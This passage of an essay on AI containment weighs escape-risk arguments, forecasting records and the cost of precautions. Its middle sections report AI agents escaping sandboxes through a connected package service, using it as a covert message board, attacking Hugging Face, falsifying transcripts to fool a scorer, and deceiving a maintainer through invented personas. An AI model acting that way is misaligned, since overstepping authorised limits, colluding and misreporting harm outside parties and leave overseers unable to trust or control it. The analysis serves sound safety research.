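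In the terms used above, harder ideas push r down. But whether they push it below 1 depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows, and AI could change that. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show that growth can accelerate even when innovation has strongly diminishing returns. A simplified version of the mathematics uses A for the level of technology and R for the amount of research:

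dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, in that each percentage gain in technology takes more work than the last. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore slows. If AI systems do the research and R grows in proportion to A, the right-hand side becomes A^(φ + λ), and percentage growth speeds up whenever φ + λ is greater than 1. For example, if λ is 0.7, growth accelerates when φ is 0.6, because the sum is 1.3, but slows when φ is 0.1, because the sum is 0.8.

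By Thorstad's own figures for semiconductors, the research needed to keep computing power doubling every two years rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Doubling at that rate increases computing power about three-million-fold over the same period. If computers had been able to do the research, and the amount they did had risen with their computing power, the supply of research would have grown far faster than the need for it.

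That is a big assumption, since research also takes equipment and experiments. Thorstad can also reply that diminishing returns are only one of his five reasons for doubt, and that he concludes only that defenders haven't met their burden of proof. Still, the reply to him shows that "ideas get harder to find" can't by itself rule out an explosion, and that someone has to estimate both the difficulty and the supply.

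The singularity hypothesis that Thorstad criticizes is also a much stronger claim than the escape claim. Its defenders usually have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. A container might fail against a system only somewhat better than the best human hackers, and nothing in Thorstad's argument makes such a system unlikely.

### Extending a trend without explaining it

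People can often predict progress without knowing how it will happen. For decades, anyone who assumed that Moore's law would continue made good outcome predictions about computers, although they couldn't have named the inventions that would keep it going.

But the trend had a cause, even if forecasters could ignore it. Companies made money from better chips and raised their research effort by roughly 7% a year, enough to offset the growing difficulty of improving them. If they had run out of money or engineers, progress would have slowed, and forecasters could not have predicted the slowdown from the trend alone.

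World population is Thorstad's example of a growth trend that slowed. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times faster than exponentially. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the data that reached infinity in 2026. The curve matched the past well. They also had a rough mechanism, since more people can produce more technology, which can support more people. Then families in one country after another began to have fewer children. Population growth slowed, and the projections Thorstad uses show population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

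A trend is safest to extend over a period that is short compared with its record, and while its inputs are still growing. A forecaster who ignores the mechanism still has to ask whether something it needs is about to run out. For AI, that means checking computing power, data, money and researchers' time, but not predicting which algorithm somebody will discover next year.

Extending a trend also predicts only what the trend measures. A test score may stop rising because the system already answers nearly every question, even though its abilities are still improving. Scores on coding problems are a much better guide to later scores on coding problems than to whether a system can escape a particular container.

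How sudden a capability gain seems can depend on how closely the observer has followed the system. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its ability seemed sudden to the public. But its developers had been measuring its strength as it improved, and most of its main components had appeared in published research. Operators who test a system every week may likewise see a steady rise, but this is only useful if they test for the abilities that matter.

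### Emergent abilities

In 2022, some abilities of language models seemed impossible to forecast, even with all the data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On several tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, scores stayed close to chance as model size increased, then rose sharply.

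Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method produced most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only when all five are right, the score is p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model has improved steadily, but the ability seems to arrive suddenly. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which demands an exact match.

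Later work supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general ability to predict text passed a threshold, even with partial-credit scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave smaller models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it without that training. In the best case, the predictions held for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

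All-or-nothing scoring may be right for containment, because a system that completes 29 of the 30 steps in an escape is still contained. Partial credit is appropriate when the goal is to understand a model's arithmetic. If the steps are independent and the system gets one try at each, a 90% success rate per step gives a 4% chance of completing all 30. At 95% per step the chance is 21%, and at 99% it is 74%. An ordinary improvement in reliability can therefore turn a system that almost never escapes into one that usually does, without any self-improvement.

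This is a much more modest mechanism for a capability jump than Good's. Operators who count only complete escapes will see none for a long time and then a rapid rise, but if they have a detailed path, they can measure the success rate at each step and see the jump coming while complete escapes are still rare. The calculation leaves out detection, which lowers the system's chance of escaping, and second attempts, which raise it.

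### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, made predictions about long-term risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers this question and three other AI benchmarks. On average across the four, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

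The tournament doesn't show that these people were wrong because they wanted to know how a result would be reached before believing in it. Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and that method doesn't require a mechanism. The experts, who knew more about how AI systems work, were less wrong. The four results also aren't independent failures, since the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The record does count against treating slow progress as the safe assumption when nobody can explain what would make progress fast.

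Other forecasters have expected AI to progress much faster than it did. In 1965, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* lists this prediction as closed and incorrect. The same year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists.

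Counting these examples would not show which side is usually right, because people collect predictions that failed. A website devoted to premature claims about superintelligence, for example, will not list the claims that were too cautious. A tournament is better evidence because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

Good and Simon argued for where AI would end up but said almost nothing about how quickly it would get there. Good's reasoning would hold equally well whether the first ultraintelligent machine appeared in 1990 or in 2090, so it gave him no grounds for choosing the twentieth century. To set a date, he needed an estimate of how hard the problem was and how fast people were solving it.

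Yudkowsky's record in the 2008 debate is mixed in a different way. He was right that AI could advance surprisingly fast, but the progress didn't come through the mechanism he described. He had expected the decisive gains to come when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to redesign itself. Instead, much of the progress came from people training larger networks on more data. He has since written that deep learning, in which large networks learn from data, scaled up and became general faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had implied.

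## Tests and recorded escapes of AI systems

Forecasts of capability don't show what an AI system would do if it could leave its container, and before 2026 there was little to observe. Since then, developers and a government institute have published controlled tests and accounts of several real incidents in which AI systems acted on computers or people their operators never meant them to reach.

What an incident shows depends on the containment, whether the operators had switched off any safeguards, and what they had told the system to do. Whether anyone had named that kind of escape route beforehand also matters to the dispute over how much mechanistic detail to demand.

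### Controlled tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for several abilities that an escaping system might need. One set of tests, RepliBench, covers the separate skills a model would use to copy itself to other computers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that success rates on such skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. However, a model that can do each part in a separate test might still fail to do them all in a row.

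In March 2026, AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to test systematically whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) The next month, it reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent didn't escape, but the result suggests that operators may not be able to keep a system from learning who is watching it.

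Developers test for similar abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, could build an attack that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer running the browser. But Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones.

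These tests measure what a model can do when asked. Testing what a model is inclined to do is harder, because researchers have to give it a task and an opportunity to go beyond that task without suggesting that it should. AISI tried this with simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that in independent tests, which OpenAI describes in its documentation, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then carried on without human approval.

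OpenAI nevertheless says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at staying within its authorised scope, and describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. This and AISI's finding could both be true, since ordinary coding work probably gives a model less reason to attack anything than a hacking challenge does. Astra may also have attacked more often partly because it is more skilful and so sees more openings, which means AISI's result doesn't show how much more inclined it was to overstep.

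### The Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had gained unauthorised access, an early real incident known mainly as an anecdote. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park. The email shows that the model had a way to reach the outside that its operators didn't expect. How much more it shows depends on which barrier the model had passed and whether anyone had told it to look for a way out.

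Much more is known about an escape that July, which began with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that later attacked an outside company ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

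Each agent had its own sandbox, a virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. The agents could install software from an internal package service, which was connected to the internet to download the packages. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated this sandbox.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewers that OpenAI uses in its products. The company had a system for monitoring models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before acting, but did not use it in these tests.

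The agents' task was to hack only the program named in the task, and only through the stated flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions made these limits clear. METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

On July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service and reached the internet. They also found they could use the service to leave messages for one another. Two days later, one agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to the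 break-in the next day.

OpenAI traces the agents' use of the package service for messages back to training runs in May, and an internal team noticed some of it that month. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service. Engineers rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed on July 7, one day before agents escaped again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

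### What the agents were after

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents then active on the board joined in, although only a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched used the board.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without hacking the target programs. But they had read in the paper that introduced ExploitGym that a second check tests whether the agent used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to fool that check, and METR concludes that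 they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI's version of the test had no second check. The agents could have submitted their flags immediately and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

Early accounts of the incident were different. In July, Booth reported that the stolen information had helped the models score higher. The same month, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was cautiously mapping out what it could do. That may fairly describe the aim, since the agents seem to have been seeking information, not trying to cause damage. But METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway because they expected it to help the group.

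One agent noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face's machines and refused to join, writing "clearly unethical. We won't." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code there, but took it as permission when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents were copies of two models in similar circumstances, so their different choices suggest that small changes in what an agent reads can determine whether it acts without authorisation.

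The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not the researchers, but researchers rely on the same transcripts. OpenAI's container therefore failed both of Babcock and colleagues' requirements, which are trustworthy observations and no unauthorised actions.

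METR's investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, so they used AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught them making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and couldn't rule out that they had lied. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR's account of the broad sequence of events is fairly reliable, since it fits OpenAI's own records, but its descriptions of motive deserve more caution.

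### Tests with a live internet connection

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its Claude models had attacked three outside companies during security tests. The exercise was a "capture the flag" contest, in which the model has to break into a target to retrieve a piece of data. According to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, Irregular ran the tests with the usual safeguards switched off, and the sandbox was still connected to the internet by mistake.

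Meta then disclosed that one of its models had attacked another company's infrastructure during a test, also run by Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. Neither company's model had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, so these incidents provide little evidence about how hard containers are to break and more about how easily competent organisations leave them open.

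AISI also had an incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models against a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker, and it switched off the developers' hacking filters. OpenAI adds that the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use the internet.

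In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions, but it thought that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

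AISI's sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems, so AISI says this wasn't a sandbox escape. It was still an escape in the broader sense, because the agents' unauthorised actions took effect outside the simulated network.

AISI's report includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so readers can calculate rates. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs (3%), so the other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43 (21%). These are rough figures for one challenge. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

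The incidents were part of a much larger set of misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. According to CyberScoop, a private cybersecurity tester disclosed that models it was using had exploited systems on the open internet. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

### Whether anyone had named the routes

| Incident | Containment | Safeguards switched off | What the system had to do | Kind of route |
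|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Sandboxes with an internet-connected package service | Hacking filters, product safeguards and reasoning monitor absent | Hack one program through one stated flaw | Software flaw in a connected service |
| Anthropic and Meta, disclosed in July and August | Test environments with internet access left on by mistake | Usual safeguards, in Anthropic's tests | Security tests; for Anthropic's models, retrieve a flag | Forgotten connection |
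| AISI, July | Sandbox with internet access left on deliberately | Hacking filters | Attack a simulated network and retrieve a flag | Permitted connection, then deception of strangers |

People had identified all these kinds of route years earlier. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers create unintended connections for their own convenience. Lampson described covert channels in 1973, and one of OpenAI's agents later called its message board a "covert mailbox". OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to stop unauthorised outbound traffic.

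In Babcock and colleagues' earlier Mario example, the system leaves its container only to score higher. OpenAI's agents had a similar motive. They attacked another company because they thought it would help them pass a test, not because they were trying to be free.

On July 7, the day before agents reached the internet, neither OpenAI nor the makers of the package service could have described the exact path, because the agents used previously unknown flaws. A sceptic who asked for the exact steps that day would have received no answer, but could have had a very good one about the kind of route, because agents had got out through the same service in May and June.

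AISI's case fits the earlier predictions less well. Since Vinge's essay, people have worried that a confined system would manipulate the people guarding it. AISI's agents instead tried to deceive strangers, which the institute says it hadn't anticipated. A list of escape routes that involved only the guards would have missed this one.

### The misconfiguration objection

Critics think these incidents show bad testing more than dangerous AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that an environment connected to a package service wasn't truly sealed. She used to audit the kind of systems found in nuclear power plants, where operators often rely on air gaps.

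Some of the agents' route was open to anyone. The Hugging Face credentials were public, and the agents launched part of the attack from a computer rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there without logging in, and that Modal's own platform was never compromised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

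The critics are right that an air gap would have stopped the attack as it happened, because every stage after the sandbox needed a network. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages in advance and then disconnected the machines. No one has published a comparable test with an air gap, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work, but the July attack is not evidence that it would have failed.

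Defenders of the escape claim reply that OpenAI didn't think it had left a way out of the environment, which it had called "highly isolated". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if they can't contain one at this level. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and that it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI could do.

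That last point is true of software with many functions and connections, but less so of a very simple container. A software barrier fails because of a particular flaw, and programmers can remove flaws and unnecessary functions. They could in principle remove every flaw, but they can't easily tell when they have, and each service they add for convenience can bring new ones. The dispute is therefore partly about how much convenience developers will give up, as it was in 2016.

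A second complaint is that the testers had told the models to hack, so it isn't very surprising that the models also tried to escape. TechRadar similarly says that the models escape because people designed them to do that kind of thing.

This explains why the agents had the skill to break in and why they thought of it, but not why they ignored the limits in their instructions, which were explicit for OpenAI's agents. The complaint is stronger against AISI's test, where the agents had internet access and no rule about how to use it. In some of AISI's runs, a badly written prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents also overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

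Impossible tasks clearly made the behaviour more likely. The public will seldom give an agent an ExploitGym problem, but ordinary users often ask for things that can't be done with the access they have given. In OpenAI's earliest case, in May, a spreadsheet task required files the agent couldn't open, and the agent tried to compromise the package service, though nobody had told it to hack anything.

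Critics also point to the missing safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is good evidence that the July behaviour is a poor guide to how often the public version would misbehave.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough if a company runs many agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of agents would attack outside systems without the safeguards and 0.01% would do so with them. In 50,000 runs, the expected number of attackers falls from 500 to five. If agents can share what they find, one of those five could show others how to attack.

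Although safeguards were missing, the models had apparently still had some training in restraint. METR understood that neither was a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol was the same model that the public used, apart from the filters. Its behaviour is therefore some evidence of what training alone achieves, and a reason not to rely on training without other barriers.

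OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company reached this conclusion after studying what the agents did, so it partly reflects hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the on-call team had let the June run continue after tracing an alert to it.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives or the models' intelligence. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told TechRadar that Anthropic's disclosure looked like a marketing move and that cheating on a task was no sign of intelligence. Companies may well benefit from making their models sound powerful, but Hugging Face had reported an attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and AISI, which doesn't sell models, had a similar incident. As for intelligence, the attack on Hugging Face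 succeeded even though it was pointless, so a container has to withstand whatever a system does, whether or not its actions make sense.

### The four claims after 2026

A sceptic can no longer reasonably doubt that an AI system could escape some containment. OpenAI's agents did so without being told to, from sandboxes the company had tested. The misconfiguration objection doesn't affect this claim, which covers badly configured containment too.

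The incidents also show that some systems will try to escape without being told to. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use or how far better training could reduce it. Nearly all the evidence comes from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and the agents were trying to complete tasks, not to gain freedom or power for its own sake. METR's inquiry didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. AISI wasn't yet sure when its agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

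It is still an open question whether a capable system would escape a container that competent people had built with care. OpenAI's sandbox was better than a careless one, because agents needed new discoveries to get out. But it had a live connection to a complicated service, and nobody was watching the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also resumed the tests within days of finding that agents had taken control of that service. None of the incidents tested the kind of layered container with detectors that Babcock and colleagues had proposed. No agent attacked AISI's sandbox, so it can't count as a success.

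The incidents are almost no evidence that escape leads to catastrophe. Hugging Face lost control of some servers and some private data, and AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' actions. Similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, as Booth notes, but the agents would have needed a reason to go there and the means to do lasting damage. The agents also didn't show that they could survive a determined effort to stop them. A large share of those on the message board stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Because so many had already stopped, the episode is weak evidence on whether people could have halted the attack at full strength.

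## How the stakes and the decision set the standard of proof

Someone who doubts that an escape will happen, or that it would end in catastrophe, can still have good reason to pay for stronger containment. People buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down. How much evidence they need before acting depends on what the action costs and how much damage it could prevent.

### The break-even probability

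Suppose a precaution costs C and would completely prevent a loss L, which otherwise happens with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is zero, but the buyer has spent C. The precaution is therefore worth taking when C is less than p × L, or in other words when:

p > C / L

Suppose a laboratory could put its test machines behind an air gap for $200,000 and would lose $20 million in a breach. The air gap costs 1% of the potential loss, so it is worth buying if the chance of a breach is above 1%. Even a manager who is 98% sure that nothing will get out should buy it. A manager who refuses because nobody has convinced them that the system will escape is asking for far more evidence than the decision requires.

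Few precautions work perfectly. If the air gap would stop only 80% of breaches, the break-even probability rises to C / (0.8 × L), or 1.25%. Adopting one precaution also reduces the value of others. If the chance of a breach starts at 5% and the air gap removes nine-tenths of it, 0.5% remains. A second $200,000 precaution isn't worth buying even if it would remove all the remaining risk, because 0.5% of $20 million is only $100,000.

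Suppose that halting a whole line of research would mean giving up $5 billion in benefits. If a breach would cause a $20 million loss, C / L is 250, and no probability of escape could justify the halt because a probability can't exceed 1. Supporters of the halt have to show that the loss could be much larger. If it were $50 billion, the break-even probability would be 10%. They therefore need to establish a higher probability than supporters of the air gap do, and for a longer chain of claims that includes the link from escape to disaster. It can therefore be reasonable to accept a rough argument for an air gap but reject the same argument for a halt.

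A short pause costs far less than a halt. If the $5 billion would arrive evenly over ten years, a two-week pause costs about $19 million. Even if the pause has only a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the $50 billion loss, it breaks even when the probability of escape is about 0.8%.

The time and computing that some real precautions took are public knowledge. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) for two weeks on the models it intended to release next. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company's expanded monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. The pause was partly a response to preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the company's critical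 level of hacking ability. OpenAI acted before it was sure, which was justified because the pause was so short.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

In an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who worry about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. He wanted a formal model, like the ones climate scientists publish, that other people could test against data.

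A model would at least make the assumptions visible. But the growth equations from the debate over self-improvement are formal models, and they produce an explosion or a plateau depending on a number that nobody has measured well. Carlsmith's six premises are a simple model too, and readers disagree about the inputs. Cowen admires climate science mostly for its data. It is reasonable to ask for a model tested against data before a government restricts a whole industry, but not before a laboratory disconnects a cable.

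Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and he thinks people who reason their way to AI catastrophe wrongly believe the future is predictable. He also expects people to grow more pessimistic the longer they talk, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future that avoids it.

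Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy in the title is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. Alexander considered three ways to rescue the argument:

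- Inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so the base rate is very low. Alexander answered that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which gives a base rate near 100%.
- Extinction is one possibility among a hundred, so its probability is about 1%. This assumes that the hundred possibilities are equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by inventing more of them.
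- A claim without proof has a probability of zero. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people dismissed human-to-human transmission because no study had shown it.

Alexander estimated a 33% chance of extinction. He also proposed that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule can't work for every statement at once, because ten incompatible stories about how AI will turn out can't each have a probability of 50%. Someone who knows there are ten also isn't totally uncertain about any one of them. So agnosticism is no more a reason for a high estimate than for a low one.

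Cowen's better argument, which Alexander mostly leaves aside, is that giving up AI would not bring safety. Cowen thinks the long period of stability that Americans are used to is ending anyway, that China might build the technology if America waits, and that AI could help with other threats to humanity's survival. In the rule, these all belong in C, because they are things people would lose by stopping. He also supports precautions such as constructive work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and has funded some of that work.

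This is a serious argument against a halt, but it also relies on prediction. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is hard to know if nobody can foresee these changes. And the argument is no reason to reject the air gap, which allows the research to continue.

### Numbers too weak for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact partly from physics. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no accepted theory of it, so forecasters can rely only on their own judgement.

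Those forecasters' accuracy on rare events is very hard to check. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should expect about three to happen. If none does, that is fairly good evidence that the figure was too high, but nobody has 300 comparable events to score. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 0.4%, and the AI experts' was about 3%. A precaution that breaks even at a 1% risk is well worth its cost if the experts' estimate is right, but not if the superforecasters' is.

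Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government needs reasons that the people it restricts could accept, and that a guess isn't such a reason. They want governments to choose policies that would help across the whole range of risk estimates, including the estimate that the risk is negligible.

The criticism of the numbers seems right, but a government can't avoid the comparison by declining to state a probability, because if it turns down a precaution, it is acting as though p were below C / L. The advice to look for policies that are good at any estimate works well for cheap measures with other benefits, such as separating networks, but it doesn't help with expensive measures that would matter only if the danger is real.

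Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI and who chairs the international report on AI safety, answered sceptics in another essay that year. He argued that nobody had shown that advanced AI would be safe, and that disagreement among informed people is itself a reason for caution when the possible harm is enormous.

The break-even rule makes this more exact. A precaution that costs $50 million and could prevent a loss of $50 billion breaks even at a probability of 0.1%. Anyone who opposes it because the danger isn't real therefore has to be more than 99.9% sure, and a claim that confident needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does. But Bengio's reply, like the rule, supports research, monitoring and better containers much more firmly than it supports a halt. The break-even probability for a halt could be 10% or more, and being unable to rule out the danger falls far short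 of that.

### Stakes large enough to justify anything

If L is large enough, C / L is practically zero, and any claim, however vague, seems to meet the standard of proof. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his example, a stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless you hand over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh your doubt, so under the rule you should pay.

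Critics of AI risk think they are being asked to act on a very improbable claim because the stakes are so large. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a critical essay, compares the campaign about extinction from AI to a political campaign for Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God however unlikely he is to exist.

Defenders, including Bengio, usually reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. Alexander mentions a survey suggesting that the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, and people routinely take precautions against smaller risks. This reply is sound if the probability has independent support. But if a listener chose 5% because it seemed a modest estimate for a claim they couldn't assess, the argument still depends entirely on the size of the stakes.

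Another reply is to lower the probability as the claimed stakes rise. Hanson suggested that very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should doubt it in proportion to the number. This answers the mugger, who can make the number as large as he likes, but it works less well for AI, because nobody made up the number of people alive.

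A third reply is that paying might not help. For all the victim knows, the stranger will kill more people if the victim pays, and the victim has no reason to think either story likelier than the other. Anyone arguing for a precaution therefore has to give some reason to think that the precaution lowers the risk more than it raises it. This is easy to do for disconnecting a container from the internet. It might be possible for halting research in one country, but anyone proposing that has to address Cowen's worry about who would continue without that country.

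The problem also disappears for most containment decisions, because they can be justified without vast stakes. The air gap breaks even if the probability of an ordinary breach is 1%, and after the incidents of 2026, a laboratory that runs hacking tests on capable agents would struggle to argue that its probability is lower. Citing extinction to justify an air gap weakens the argument, because a sceptic can then reject it without disputing the risk of a breach.

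### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. People generally accept that someone who wants to restrict others should justify the restriction, and that someone who exposes others to a risk should justify the exposure. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a drug is safe before they sell it. Both norms apply to AI, which is one reason the two sides keep repeating the same arguments.

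A campaigner who wants a law against a type of research asks everyone else to give something up, and should have to show that the danger is large. A developer who says a container will hold asks employees, neighbours and the public to rely on it. The developer also has the design, the logs and the test results, while METR's investigators had six days on site. So it makes little sense to ask outsiders to identify the exact hole in a system they can't examine.

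Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove a system has no escape route, because a critic can always think of one more. If developers had to rule out every conceivable escape, no system would ever pass. So the standard has to be lower than proof, and some condition has to trigger it.

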